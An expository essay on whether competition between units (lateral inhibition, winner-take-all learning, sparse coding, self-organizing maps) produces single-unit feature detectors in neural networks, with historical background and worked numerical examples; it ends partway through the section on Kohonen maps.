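# Competitive learning, lateral inhibition and sparse coding as evidence that sparsity gives single-unit feature detectors

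## What it means for a single unit to detect a feature

Competitive learning, lateral inhibition and sparse coding make the units of an artificial neural network compete, so that few are active at once. A unit, or neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results, and turns the sum into a single number, its activity. Between 1973 and the late 1990s, researchers built several families of such networks and trained them on bars, letters and photographs without labels. After training, many units each responded to one recognizable pattern, such as a bar at one angle, a letter in one position, or an edge at one place.

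A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as an edge at a particular location. A single-unit feature detector is a unit that responds to one feature and to little else. The older networks seem to show that competition produces such detectors. If so, making the neurons of a modern network compete should produce them there too, and a person could find out what the network represents by examining one neuron at a time. Whether that follows depends on what the older units detected and why, and on distinctions that the words "detector" and "sparse" tend to blur.

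### Oriented cells and the neuron doctrine

The model for a single-unit detector came from the brain. In 1958 the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats and listened to the cells' impulses over a loudspeaker. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, the cells stayed silent when they showed the cats spots of light. Then they inserted a glass slide with a black dot into the instrument, and one cell "went off like a machine gun". The cell was responding to a line, the thin moving shadow cast by the edge of the slide, rather than to the dot.

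Hubel and Wiesel described such cells further in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (1959) and *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex* (1962). Most cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process input from the eyes, responded to a bar or edge at one angle within one small region of the visual field. The pattern of input to which a cell responds is its receptive field. As *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative* summarizes their criteria, Hubel and Wiesel called a cell "simple" if its receptive field had separate regions where light excited and inhibited it, the effects of light added up roughly linearly, and the regions cancelled out under even lighting. They called the remaining cells "complex", and the responses of these cells depended much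 less on the bar's exact position.

In 1972, the physiologist Horace Barlow drew a general doctrine from recordings like these in *Single Units and Sensation*. He held that the activity of a single cell stands for a meaningful event in the world, and that at the higher levels of the brain, a small number of active cells out of a very large population make up what an animal perceives. *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* (Földiák, 2002) reports Barlow's view that cells should represent "suspicious coincidences", which are combinations of simpler features that occur together more often than chance would allow.

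This neuron doctrine is more modest than the idea of a "grandmother cell", a single cell for each familiar person or thing. That idea began as a joke, and Barlow criticized it. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that the human "Jennifer Aniston neuron", the nearest thing to a real grandmother cell, also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in a television comedy. Földiák points out that an experimenter can show a cell only a limited number of stimuli, so a cell that responds to very few of them may still respond to something nobody tried. The same is true of a unit in an artificial network, although the experimenter can test far more inputs there.

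Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart argued for the rival position in a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). The obvious scheme, they wrote, is a local representation, with one unit for each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities. Their main argument for distributed representations was that they generalize automatically. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If chimpanzees and gorillas are similar patterns over the same units, the weight changes that store this fact will also raise the network's estimate of how likely gorillas are to like onions. With one unit per animal, learning about chimpanzees doesn't affect the estimate for gorillas unless the designer adds another mechanism.

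They also argued that local schemes have trouble with new concepts, because the network must find a spare unit that already has the right connections. In a network of a million units, each connected at random to ten thousand others, the chance that at least one unit connects to all six units in a given set is about one in a million.

The local and distributed views of coding are partly compatible. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart described each active unit as standing for a "microfeature" of the item, so the units in their distributed pattern for a chimpanzee could each be quite meaningful. Földiák similarly notes that a busy visual scene may have a distributed code while the features of objects within it have local ones. For example, a unit that responds to vertical edges is a local code for vertical edges and a small part of a distributed code for faces. Whether single units detect features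 therefore depends on which features are meant. Physiologists have not settled the debate between single-cell and population coding in the brain either. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of monkey visual cortex, found that a description in words could capture the selectivity of most single neurons, but it did not resolve that debate.

### Units, bases and rotations

Before asking whether a unit in an artificial network detects a feature, we need to ask whether the units are special at all. In a layer with two units, the activities for each input form a pair of numbers, the layer's activity vector, which can be drawn as a point on a plane. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), along which only one unit's activity changes, are the unit axes. They form a basis for the plane, meaning a set of directions that can be used to give any point's coordinates. Other perpendicular pairs would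 serve as well, and rotating one pair into another preserves all distances between points.

Suppose a horizontal bar produces the activity vector (2, 0) and a vertical bar produces (0, 2). Each unit is a perfect detector. A unit in the next layer with weights (1, 0) computes 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2 for the horizontal bar and 0 for the vertical bar. Rotating the activities by 45 degrees changes the horizontal bar's vector to (1.41, 1.41) and the vertical bar's to (−1.41, 1.41). Neither unit is now a detector, and the second has the same activity for both bars. But if the next unit's weights rotate by the same angle, to (0.71, 0.71), it still computes 2 for the horizontal bar and 0 for the vertical bar.

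The same holds for a linear layer of any size, where the activities are plain weighted sums. If h is the activity vector, V the matrix of the next layer's weights and R a rotation, then replacing h by Rh and V by VR⁻¹ gives VR⁻¹Rh = Vh. The weights leading into the layer can apply the rotation, so the result is an ordinary network of the same shape that computes the same function with different units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use this argument in *Toy Models of Superposition* to define a non-privileged basis. When a layer's axes are interchangeable, we have no reason to expect its individual units to mean anything.

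Most networks apply a function to each unit's activity separately, and this breaks the symmetry. The most common one, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. It would turn the rotated vertical bar from (−1.41, 1.41) into (0, 1.41), and the next unit would compute 1 where it should compute 0. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which linear changes the next layer can undo for various functions. It can undo any invertible change when there is no such function, but with a ReLU it can undo only a reordering of the units and a rescaling of each by a positive factor. They checked this on a small image classifier by transforming one layer, freezing the network up to that point and retraining the rest. Random rotations reduced accuracy considerably more than reorderings and rescalings did.

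Competition between units also gives a layer a privileged basis, because it is defined in terms of individual units. A common form in sparse coding is the L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute activities. The penalty for the vector (2, 0) is 2, while the penalty for its rotated version (1.41, 1.41), which has the same length and carries the same information, is 2.83. The penalty therefore favors the original axes, and this part of the inference from the older networks is sound.

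### Privileged axes, aligned features and one feature per unit

However, a privileged basis does not by itself give single-unit detectors. One claim is that a layer's unit axes are privileged. A second is that features are aligned with those axes, so that each feature's direction in activity space lies along one of them. A third is that each unit carries only one feature. People often move from one of these claims to another without noticing, but small examples show that one can be true when another is false.

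In another example with two ReLU units, two features have strengths p and q, neither of which is ever negative. The first feature contributes to the activities in the direction (2, 1) and the second in the direction (1, 2), so the activities are 2p + q and p + 2q. The ReLU makes the unit axes privileged, yet neither feature lies along an axis, and both units respond to both features. The network loses no information, because the next layer can recover p exactly as two thirds of the first activity minus one third of the second. As Elhage and colleagues note, a privileged basis makes features more likely to align with units but does not guarantee that they will.

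Features can also align with units without there being one feature per unit. Suppose the two units represent three features, with cat faces and car fronts both along (1, 0) and grass along (0, 1). Every feature lies exactly along a unit's axis, but the first unit responds to both cats and cars. Such a unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features. The layer is also in superposition, meaning that it stores more features than it has units by using overlapping directions (here two of them coincide). More often, the directions overlap only in part and each feature spreads over several units, so the layer has neither alignment nor one feature per unit.

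Measurements on trained networks support these distinctions. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) examined 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, trained to recognize kinds of place. For each unit, they marked the parts of images where its activity was in its top 0.5 per cent and compared these with outlines that people had drawn around lamps, wheels and many other things. When they applied a random rotation to the layer, the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 per cent, even though the network would classify images exactly as before if the rotation were undone before the next layer.

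This is good evidence that AlexNet's features tend to align with its unit axes, but much weaker evidence that each unit carries only one feature. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if the overlap between its marked area and the concept's outline was more than 4 per cent of the area the two covered together, which is a low threshold. If a unit passed for several concepts, they kept only the best match. Godfrey and colleagues later ran a similar test on ResNet-50, a deeper image classifier. Rotation reduced the share of interpretable units in the ordinary network but not in a version without an activation function at the tested layer, which suggests that the alignment depends on the privileged basis.

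The tendency for features to align with single units is much weaker in language models. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied the residual stream of 12 models, the running total to which each block of the network adds its output. They paired each unit in one model with the most similar unit in another and measured how well the pairs agreed on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a small difference that appeared in every pair of models. Single units also matched linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, somewhat better than random directions did. But the best rotation they could find matched far better than the models' own axes, so most of the structure they were looking for does not lie along single units. They add that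 a privileged axis need not carry a single feature. Their method tests whether a unit is more informative than a random direction, and a polysemantic unit can easily pass that test.

### Three meanings of "sparse"

The word "sparse" is also ambiguous. Willmore and Tolhurst (2001) pointed out in *Characterizing the sparseness of neural codes* that researchers had been using it for two different properties. A code has population sparseness if few units are active for each input, and lifetime sparseness if each unit is active for few inputs.

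A layer of 100 units and a set of 100 inputs can show the difference between lifetime sparseness, where each unit responds to few inputs, and population sparseness, where each input activates few units. If all the units are active for one input and silent for the rest, each unit has high lifetime sparseness, but that one input activates the whole layer. If the same unit is active for every input and the other 99 never are, each input activates only one unit in a hundred, but that unit detects nothing. The average activity is 1 per cent in both cases. For units that are simply on or off, the average must be the same over units as over inputs, which may be why the two properties are easy to confuse. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, use perfectly correlated units as a counterexample of this kind. They conclude that a measure of how selective the units are needs a further requirement,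 naturally that the input can be reconstructed from the code.

Willmore and Tolhurst compared several codes for natural images and found that lifetime sparseness, measured by how sharply peaked each unit's responses were, did not correlate with population sparseness, which is high when few units are active per input. Filters resembling V1 simple cells had rather low population sparseness. Principal components, the patterns along which the images vary most, had the highest, but they look nothing like V1 cells. Keeping few units active per input therefore doesn't guarantee units like those Hubel and Wiesel found.

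"Sparse" can also describe the world. Foldiak and Endres observe that an image may contain millions of pixels and still have relatively few causes, such as the objects in the scene and their positions, out of a very large number of possible causes. They suggest that this is why looking for sparse components can find real causes. Elhage and colleagues also call features sparse when they are rarely present. But in their networks, features that seldom occur together seldom interfere, so a network can store more features than it has units, and single units then stop corresponding to single features.

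Sparseness alone does not make a unit meaningful. Földiák describes a hypothetical code that assigns each item a few randomly chosen units from a large pool. This code can be as sparse as one in which every unit stands for a property of the item, but one cannot infer any of the item's properties from the activity of a single unit. Barlow claimed both that the brain's code is sparse and that its elements are meaningful, and the second claim needs separate evidence.

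### The inference in four premises

With these distinctions in place, the argument from the older networks to modern ones needs four premises:

1. The older networks with competition between units learned single-unit feature detectors.
2. Competition was the cause.
3. Each unit detected one feature that was really in the data.
4. Modern networks meet the same conditions.

Published results mostly settle whether the older networks learned detectors, though the answer depends on how researchers tested the units and what else the units responded to. It is harder to establish that competition caused the detectors to form, because every one of these networks combined it with other ingredients, such as a learning rule, a requirement to reconstruct the input, preprocessing of the images and the images themselves. To see what competition contributed, one has to remove it and keep the rest, and if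 edge detectors still appear, competition did not produce them.

A unit can also respond selectively to a pattern that is not a true feature of the data. If ten units compete over a hundred kinds of input, they will divide the inputs into groups that may depend as much on the number of units as on the structure of the data. The best tests use artificial data, where the experimenter knows the true features and can compare them with what the units learned.

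The comparison with modern networks raises the questions of whether a layer has enough units for the features it represents and whether anything in the layer makes those units compete. Elhage and colleagues report that some vision models have many neurons that correspond to clean features, while such neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

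## Lateral inhibition and winner-take-all competitive learning

Units in the earliest of these networks competed through lateral inhibition, in which an active unit lowers the activity of others in the same layer through its connections to them. Physiologists had found such connections in the eye of the horseshoe crab before anyone used them in a network that learns.

### Inhibition in the horseshoe crab's eye

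The compound eyes of the horseshoe crab, *Limulus*, consist of many small light receptors called ommatidia. Hartline, Wagner and Ratliff (1956), in *Inhibition in the Eye of Limulus*, describe each ommatidium as a single unit that sends impulses along its own optic nerve fiber. On their way out of the eye, these fibers run through a mesh of other nerve fibers that connects the ommatidia to one another.

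Haldan Keffer Hartline had noticed the effect of these links much earlier. According to *Twenty-four visits to Stockholm*, Rockefeller University's history of its Nobel Prizes, he saw from the late 1930s that light on one part of the eye sometimes slowed firing in another. He did not pursue the observation until better instruments arrived in the 1950s.

Hartline and Floyd Ratliff then recorded from two ommatidia at once and gave each its own light. Each fired more slowly with both lights on than with its own light alone. An ommatidium inhibited its neighbor only when it fired above a certain rate. Each additional impulse above that rate reduced the neighbor's firing by a constant fraction of an impulse, which was at least 0.2 in some pairs. The inhibition depended on how fast the ommatidium fired rather than on how much light reached it. When Hartline and Ratliff lit a third area that inhibited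 only one member of a pair, the other member fired faster because its neighbor now inhibited it less.

### From sharpening to selection

Two equations describe a pair of units that inhibit each other in this way. Let e₁ and e₂ be the activities that the units would have alone, and let k be the activity that each loses per 1.0 of activity in the other. If we leave out the threshold and use the same k in both directions (in the crab the two directions sometimes differed), the activities a₁ and a₂ settle where

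a₁ = e₁ − k a₂
a₂ = e₂ − k a₁

Suppose the input drives the units at 1.0 and 0.8. With k = 0.5, they settle at 0.8 and 0.4, since 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8 and 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Both units are less active than before, but the stronger is now twice as active as the weaker, instead of 1.25 times. With k = 0.2, a strength found in the crab, the ratio would be 1.4. Weak inhibition like this increases the difference between units but leaves both active.

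With k = 0.9, the equations give 1.47 and −0.53. Firing rates cannot be negative, so the weaker unit stops at zero and no longer inhibits the stronger unit, which returns to 1.0. This is winner-take-all competition, and it differs from the earlier case only in the strength of the inhibition. In this example, the weaker unit falls silent whenever k is 0.8 or more. If k is above 1.25, however, the more weakly driven unit can win if it is active first, so the result depends on recent activity as well as on the input. With k = 1.3, its activity of 0.8 would inhibit the other unit by 1.04, which is more than that unit's whole drive.

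Many models add self-excitation. In *Neural Network Models for Pattern Recognition and Associative Memory*, Carpenter (1992) describes networks in which each unit excites itself and its close neighbors and inhibits units further away. Stephen Grossberg showed in 1973 that the behavior of such networks depends on how a unit's signal grows with its activity. If the signal grows faster than linearly, the network selects a single winner. Suppose the signal is the square of the activity. A unit with activity 1.0 then sends itself a signal of 1.0, while a unit with activity 0.8 sends itself only 0.64, so the ratio between them grows with each round of feedback. With an S-shaped function, the network suppresses weak activity and exaggerates differences but can leave several units active.

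The term "lateral inhibition" therefore means little without a model's equations. *Self-organization of Serial Order in Behavior* calls the bare statement that a model uses lateral inhibition "vacuous", because the mathematician Stephen Smale proved in 1976 that competitive systems can have any dynamics.

Lateral inhibition changes the activities that a given set of weights produces, but not the weights themselves. A detector develops only if a learning rule then uses those activities to change the weights.

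### Orientation-selective cells from nine bars

In *Self-Organization of Orientation Sensitive Cells in the Striate Cortex*, von der Malsburg (1973) combined lateral inhibition with such a rule. He wanted to explain how the orientation-sensitive cells that Hubel and Wiesel had found could develop without genes specifying every connection.

His model has 169 excitatory and 169 inhibitory cells arranged in a hexagonal sheet. Nineteen fibers carry input from a small "retina", and each fiber connects to every excitatory cell with a random strength. An active excitatory cell excites its immediate neighbors of both kinds, and an active inhibitory cell inhibits the excitatory cells in the next ring out. A cell's output is the amount by which its excitation exceeds a threshold. Learning changes only the connections from the retina, while those within the sheet stay fixed.

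The learning rule is Hebbian, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection grows stronger when the cells at both its ends are active together. If cell k has output E while fiber i is active, the connection between them grows by 0.05 × E. This rule alone would let connections grow without limit, so von der Malsburg then rescaled all 19 connections to the cell to return their sum to a fixed value. A connection can therefore grow only if others shrink, so a cell that comes to respond more to one bar must respond less to something else.

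He showed the network nine bars at different angles, each of which activated seven of the 19 fibers. After 20 presentations of the whole set, most excitatory cells responded to a single range of angles:

| | One range of angles | Several separate ranges | No response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 87 | 70 | 12 |
| After 20 presentations | 118 | 8 | 43 |
| After 100 presentations | 147 | 1 | 21 |

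These cells are selective, but few are specific to one bar. After 100 presentations, eight cells responded to exactly one of the nine bars, and 132 responded to two to four neighboring bars. Just over half of the cells already had a single preferred range before learning. Neighboring bars share fibers, so even a cell with random connections receives similar excitation from similar angles. Learning mainly removed second preferences and steepened the responses.

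To assess how much inhibition contributed to this selectivity, von der Malsburg compared the trained cells' total activity with their excitation alone. Inhibition made the cells' preferred ranges slightly narrower, and in 20 cells it suppressed a second range altogether. In the other selective cells, the learned connections from the retina already favored one range. However, this comparison removes inhibition only after training, so it doesn't show what the cells would have learned without inhibition. Von der Malsburg regarded inhibition as necessary to keep the excitation in the sheet from growing out of control.

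The network can also learn from noisy input. Von der Malsburg gave every cell a new random input at each presentation, large enough to obscure the differences between the bars. Before learning, six presentations of the same bar produced very different sets of active cells. After 20 rounds of learning, the average uncertainty about whether a cell would respond had fallen from 0.67 to 0.20 bits.

The nine bars differed only in orientation, so the experiment could hardly have produced detectors for anything else. The stimuli did not need to be bars, because the network has no information about where the retinal cells lie and can use only the overlap between patterns in the fibers they activate. Von der Malsburg later tested 45 other patterns on the trained network and found that the cells responded more weakly to patterns that overlapped less with the training bars. Patterns that shared only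 two fibers with any bar produced a weaker response than they had before training.

Neighboring cells came to prefer similar angles, as they do in the cortex, because they excited each other and so learned from the same bars. Kohonen's self-organizing maps later isolated this effect.

### Rumelhart and Zipser's rule

Rumelhart and Zipser (1985), in *Feature Discovery by Competitive Learning*, removed most of the biological detail and kept three properties: the units differ slightly at the start, each has a limited total weight, and they compete to respond.

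The limit on weight matters as much as the competition. In the 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt tried to make a perceptron, an early kind of learning network, sort patterns into two sets without a teacher. His rule strengthened the active inputs when a pattern fell into one set and weakened them when it fell into the other. As Rumelhart and Zipser explain, the set that started with more patterns received more reinforcement, and its weights grew without limit until every pattern ended up in that set. Rosenblatt solved the problem by shrinking all the weights by a fixed fraction before each increase.

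In Rumelhart and Zipser's network, each layer consists of one or more groups of units, and every unit in a group receives the same input lines. A line is either active, with value 1, or inactive, with value 0. A unit's weights are never negative and add up to 1. The unit with the largest weighted sum wins and takes the value 1, while the rest of its group takes the value 0. Only the winner learns. It gives up a fraction g of each of its weights and shares the proceeds equally among the active lines. If a pattern has n active lines, and cᵢ is the value of line i, the winner's weight on that line changes by

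Δwᵢ = g (cᵢ / n) − g wᵢ

For example, a network might have four input lines, two units and g = 0.2. Unit A has weights (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and unit B has weights (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4). If a pattern activates lines 1 and 2, the weighted sums are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, so A wins. A keeps 80 per cent of each weight and adds 0.1 to the weight on each active line, which gives (0.42, 0.34, 0.16, 0.08). These weights still add up to 1. If the same pattern appears again, A's weighted sum will be 0.76 and B's will still be 0.3.

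Learning reaches an equilibrium when, on average, each weight gains as much as it loses. If all patterns have n active lines, this happens when

wᵢ = (1/n) × (the probability that line i is active when the unit wins)

A unit's weights are thus an average of the patterns it wins. For instance, a unit that wins the patterns {1, 2} and {1, 3} equally often ends with weights (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0).

This formula also shows that without competition, if every unit learned equally from every pattern, each would end with the average of all the patterns. The units would all be the same, and the same rule applied to the same data would produce no detectors. Competition is therefore a cause of the differences between units in this family of networks.

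Rumelhart and Zipser also give a geometric picture. Each pattern is a point in a space with one dimension for each input line, and each unit's weights are a point in the same space. If all patterns have the same number of active lines, the points lie roughly on the surface of a sphere. The winner is the unit whose weights lie nearest to the pattern, and learning moves those weights a fraction g of the way toward it. If the patterns form three well-separated clusters and the group has three units, each unit normally ends up near the center of one cluster. (The picture is approximate, because the rule fixes the sum of the weights and not the length of the weight vector.)

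Competitive learning is therefore a form of clustering. It closely resembles k-means, a standard statistical method that assigns each data point to the nearest of k centers, then moves each center to the average of its points. Whether a cluster center is also a feature depends on the data.

### Halves of a grid

Rumelhart and Zipser's simplest patterns were dipoles, which have two active lines. They treated 16 input lines as a 4 by 4 grid and used only the 24 dipoles whose two lines were adjacent. The network received the lines in no particular order, so only the choice of patterns carried information about the grid. After 400 presentations, a group of two units had divided the grid into two halves. The border was usually horizontal or vertical and rarely diagonal.

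The network had recovered the layout of the grid from the overlaps between patterns, but nothing in the data separated the two halves. The network divided the grid in two because it had two units, and different starting weights produced different borders.

Rumelhart and Zipser explained mathematically why the halves were compact and equal. They measured an equilibrium's stability by how far the winner's weighted sum exceeds the losers' sums on average. For dipoles, the most stable state minimizes the sum of B/N over all units, where N is the number of patterns a unit wins and B is the number of overlaps between those patterns and patterns won by other units. Short borders reduce B. For two units with a given border, equal shares also reduce the sum. If B is 4 for each unit, splitting 24 patterns into 12 and 12 gives 4/12 + 4/12 = 0.67, while splitting them into 6 and 18 gives 4/6 + 4/18 =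 0.89. The rule thus tends to give units equally large groups of similar patterns, even where the data contain no boundary.

Competitive learning does not always find the most stable state. With four units and 4,000 presentations, three units came to respond to compact squares of the grid, while the fourth responded to two separate regions. The fourth unit resembles a polysemantic one, although only one unit in the group could be active at a time.

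### Letters and words

For their next experiments, Rumelhart and Zipser drew pairs of letters on a grid of 7 by 14 input lines. With the pairs AA, AB, BA and BB, a group of two units became letter detectors. In some runs, one unit responded to AA and AB and the other to BA and BB, so the units detected whether the left letter was A or B. In other runs, they detected the right letter. When Rumelhart and Zipser used a group of four units instead, the units became word detectors, each responding to one whole pair.

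The number of units also determined the result with eight letter pairs, in which the left letter was A or B and the right letter was A, B, C or D. When there were two units, they always became detectors for the left letter, and when there were four, they always became detectors for the right letter. All these detectors correspond to real properties of the data. However, the data and the learning rule were the same in both cases, so someone who examined only the trained units would find different "features" depending on how many units the designer had supplied.

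A simplified version with one input line per letter shows another limit on what these units detect. Lines 1 and 2 stand for A and B on the left, and lines 3 and 4 stand for A and B on the right. A unit that wins AA and AB ends with weights (0.5, 0, 0.25, 0.25), while the other unit, which wins BA and BB, ends with (0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25). For AA, the weighted sums are 0.75 and 0.25, and for BA they are 0.25 and 0.75. The right-hand letter adds 0.25 to both sums, so it never affects which unit wins, even though half of each unit's weight is on the right-hand letters. Rumelhart and Zipser found the same pattern in the weights of their full-sized network. Such a unit detects a letter on the left only in comparison with the other unit, and its weights alone would be a misleading guide to what it detects.

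The similarity between letters also affected how the units grouped them. In the font Rumelhart and Zipser used, A looks like E and B looks like S. When they presented these four letters one at a time to two units, one unit came to respond to A and E and the other to B and S, with the largest weights on the strokes that each pair shared. They then added a second letter on the right, using the pairs AA, BA, SB and EB. Because A and B now appeared with the same right-hand letter, as did S and E, the units grouped the left-hand letters that way instead. They kept this grouping after the right-hand letter was removed. A second input that is correlated with the first can therefore act as a teaching signal, even though the learning rule doesn't use labels.

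### Horizontal and vertical lines

Competitive learning failed on a task that looks easier. Rumelhart and Zipser showed a group of two units the six horizontal and six vertical lines of a 6 by 6 grid. They wanted one unit to respond to all the horizontal lines and the other to all the vertical ones.

No choice of weights lets one unit beat the other on all six horizontal lines. Together the lines cover every cell of the grid exactly once, so each unit's weighted sums for them add up to its total weight. A unit that won on all six would need a larger total weight than the other, but both totals are 1.

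Each unit responded to three horizontal and three vertical lines, which destroyed the information that the task required. A weaker result would still have been useful. If one group had divided only the vertical lines between its units, and another group only the horizontal lines, a unit in the next layer could have distinguished the two kinds.

Overlap between patterns is again the cause. Two horizontal lines share no cells, so the network cannot treat them as similar, but every horizontal line shares a cell with every vertical line. At the resulting equilibrium, a unit's weighted sum is 0.25 for each of its own six lines and 0.08 for each of the other six. The units are highly selective and the classification is stable, but no one would describe the groups as features of the images.

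To fix this, Rumelhart and Zipser doubled the width of the grid and added a "teaching" pattern on the left. One fixed horizontal line appeared there with every horizontal line on the right, and one fixed vertical line with every vertical line. Two units then separated horizontal from vertical lines perfectly, but they relied only on the teaching pattern. Each cell on the right was active equally often for both units, so the weights there were all equal, and without the teaching pattern the units responded at random.

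Groups of four units worked better. Two units in the group split the vertical lines, three each, and the other two split the horizontal lines. Since each unit now won only some of the lines of one kind, its weights on the right were no longer uniform, and it still classified the lines correctly without the teaching pattern.

To solve the problem completely, Rumelhart and Zipser fed two such groups of four units into a group of two. Each line activated one unit in each of the first two groups. These groups usually divided the lines differently, so two vertical lines that activated different units in one group could share a unit in the other. Vertical lines never shared a unit with horizontal ones. The final layer therefore received overlapping dipoles, which it could sort. One of its units came to respond to vertical lines and the other to horizontal lines, and both also worked without the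 teaching pattern.

The network learned the detectors its designers wanted only after they added input that marked each line as horizontal or vertical. Without that input, competition grouped the lines differently, with no sign that anything was wrong.

### Units that never win

Only winning units learn, so a unit with poor starting weights may never learn. This happened with the letter patterns, which left many lines of the grid inactive throughout. If most of a unit's weight was on those lines, its weighted sum was always low, so it always lost and its weights never changed. Geometrically, every pattern was closer to some other unit.

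If all but one of a group's units are dead in this way, the group still has high population sparseness, but its one active unit responds to every input and so doesn't detect any particular feature.

Rumelhart and Zipser tried two remedies. In "leaky learning", losing units follow the same rule as the winner but learn much more slowly, at about a tenth of the winner's rate in their experiments. Suppose a unit starts with all its weight on inactive lines and learns at a rate of 0.01 when it loses. After losing 100 times, it has moved about 63 per cent of its weight to lines that the patterns use, and it may then start to win. The equilibrium analysis still holds as long as losers learn far more slowly than winners. If losers learned as fast as winners, all the units would converge on the same average.

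Their other remedy gives each unit an adjustable threshold, much like one in a 1982 model by Elie Bienenstock, Leon Cooper and Paul Munro. A unit lowers its threshold each time it loses and raises it each time it wins, so a unit that keeps losing becomes increasingly sensitive until it captures a pattern. Rumelhart and Zipser found that both methods gave similar results in practice, but warned that adjustable thresholds might distort the competition, because the nearest unit no longer always wins. If the thresholds push every unit to win equally often, a common pattern may take up several units while several rare patterns share one.

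### When the categories keep changing

The detectors can also change after they have formed, even if the patterns stay the same and only the order in which they appear changes. Suppose that patterns lie at 1, 5 and 9 on a line, and that one unit sits at 3 and covers the patterns at 1 and 5, while a second unit sits at 9 and covers the pattern there. A long run of the pattern at 1 pulls the first unit down to about 1. The pattern at 5 is now about equally far from both units, so a small fluctuation can let the second unit win it and move toward it.

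Grossberg studied this problem in 1976 for a very similar network. Rumelhart and Zipser report that he proved such a network finds a perfectly stable classification if the patterns are sparse enough or the group has enough units, and that it can be unstable otherwise. "Sparse" here describes the set of patterns, which must be few or well separated for the number of units. In most of Rumelhart and Zipser's own experiments, the patterns far outnumbered the units and no perfectly stable classification existed. They expected only that the network would spend most of its time in the more stable states.

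Grossberg (1987) argued against them in *Competitive Learning* that his earlier work had already shown unstable learning in all the models they described. Carpenter gives two reasons for the instability. First, the winning unit may match the input badly and win only because the others match it even worse, and it then moves toward an input that doesn't belong with the unit's other inputs. Second, every update weakens the trace of earlier patterns, so the weights can drift far even if each step is small and each match is good. Slower learning reduces both effects, but the network then has to see every pattern many times.

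Grossberg's own solution, adaptive resonance theory, adds connections from the winning unit back to the input layer. These carry a learned template of the patterns the unit has won before. If the template matches the current input too poorly, the network switches the winner off before it can learn and searches for another unit. The designer sets a "vigilance" parameter that determines how good the match must be, and therefore how similar two inputs must be to share a category. In Rumelhart and Zipser's networks, the number of units largely determined how similar they had to be.

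### One category per group

Because exactly one unit in a group wins, a group of M units divides all inputs into M categories that do not overlap. Rumelhart and Zipser describe the group as one feature with M possible values. This works well when inputs fall into exclusive classes, such as the letter in one position, but badly when several independent things can be present together. If an image can contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither, no single group can represent the two bars with two separate active units. At best, it can have one unit for each of the four combinations.

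Several groups that receive the same input can avoid this restriction. One group might detect the horizontal bar and another the vertical bar, so that the active units together describe the image. This code is distributed across groups, though each unit may still be meaningful on its own, and it needs far fewer units to distinguish the same number of patterns. Ten units in a single group can distinguish ten categories, but ten units in five groups of two can distinguish up to 2⁵ = 32. For pairs of letters from the full alphabet, one group would need 676 word detectors, while two groups of 26 letter detectors could represent the same pairs with 52 units.

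This economy depends on the groups learning different things, which the rule does not ensure because each group learns independently. With the pairs AA, AB, BA and BB, two groups of two units might both learn to detect the left letter, leaving the right letter undetected. Rumelhart and Zipser relied on random starting weights to make groups differ, and in the line experiment this was usually enough. They noted that groups could be made to "repel" one another but did not pursue the idea. Later networks learn this kind of inhibition from correlations between units, or drop the separate groups and keep only the k most active units in the whole layer.

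## Kohonen's self-organizing maps

Two units in a winner-take-all group can swap all their weights without changing how the group divides the inputs, so it doesn't matter which unit learns which pattern. In von der Malsburg's sheet, a cell's position did matter a little, because neighbors excited each other and came to prefer similar angles. Teuvo Kohonen, of the Helsinki University of Technology, built a learning rule around this effect. His self-organizing map places the units on a fixed grid and makes neighboring units learn together.

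### Winners and their neighbors

Kohonen (1982), in *Self-Organized Formation of Topologically Correct Feature Maps*, described a grid of units that all receive the same input, each with one weight per input line. For each input, the unit that matches it best wins. The winner moves its weights toward the input, as in ordinary competitive learning, but its neighbors on the grid do too, whether or not they match the input.

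Kohonen (2013), in *Essentials of the self-organizing map*, gives the rule in its now standard form. If x is the input, mᵢ the weights of unit i, and c the winner, meaning the unit whose weights lie nearest to x, then every unit changes by

Δmᵢ = h (x − mᵢ), where h = α exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the distance between unit i and the winner on the grid, α is the learning rate and σ is the width of the neighborhood. The unit whose weights are closest to the input wins, and the other units' distance from it on the grid determines how much they learn from that input.

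Suppose five units stand in a line and each has a single weight. The input is 0.8, α is 0.5 and σ is 1. Unit 4 has the nearest weight, so it wins:

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Steps from the winner | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction moved toward the input (h) | 0.006 | 0.068 | 0.303 | 0.500 | 0.303 |
| Weight after | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.59 |

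Unit 2's weight was closer to the input of 0.8 than the weights of units 3 and 5, but it moved less because unit 2 is further from the winner on the line. The line is still out of order, though smoother than before. The sum of the differences between adjacent weights fell from 1.80 to 1.33. If only the winner had learned, it would have fallen to 1.70.

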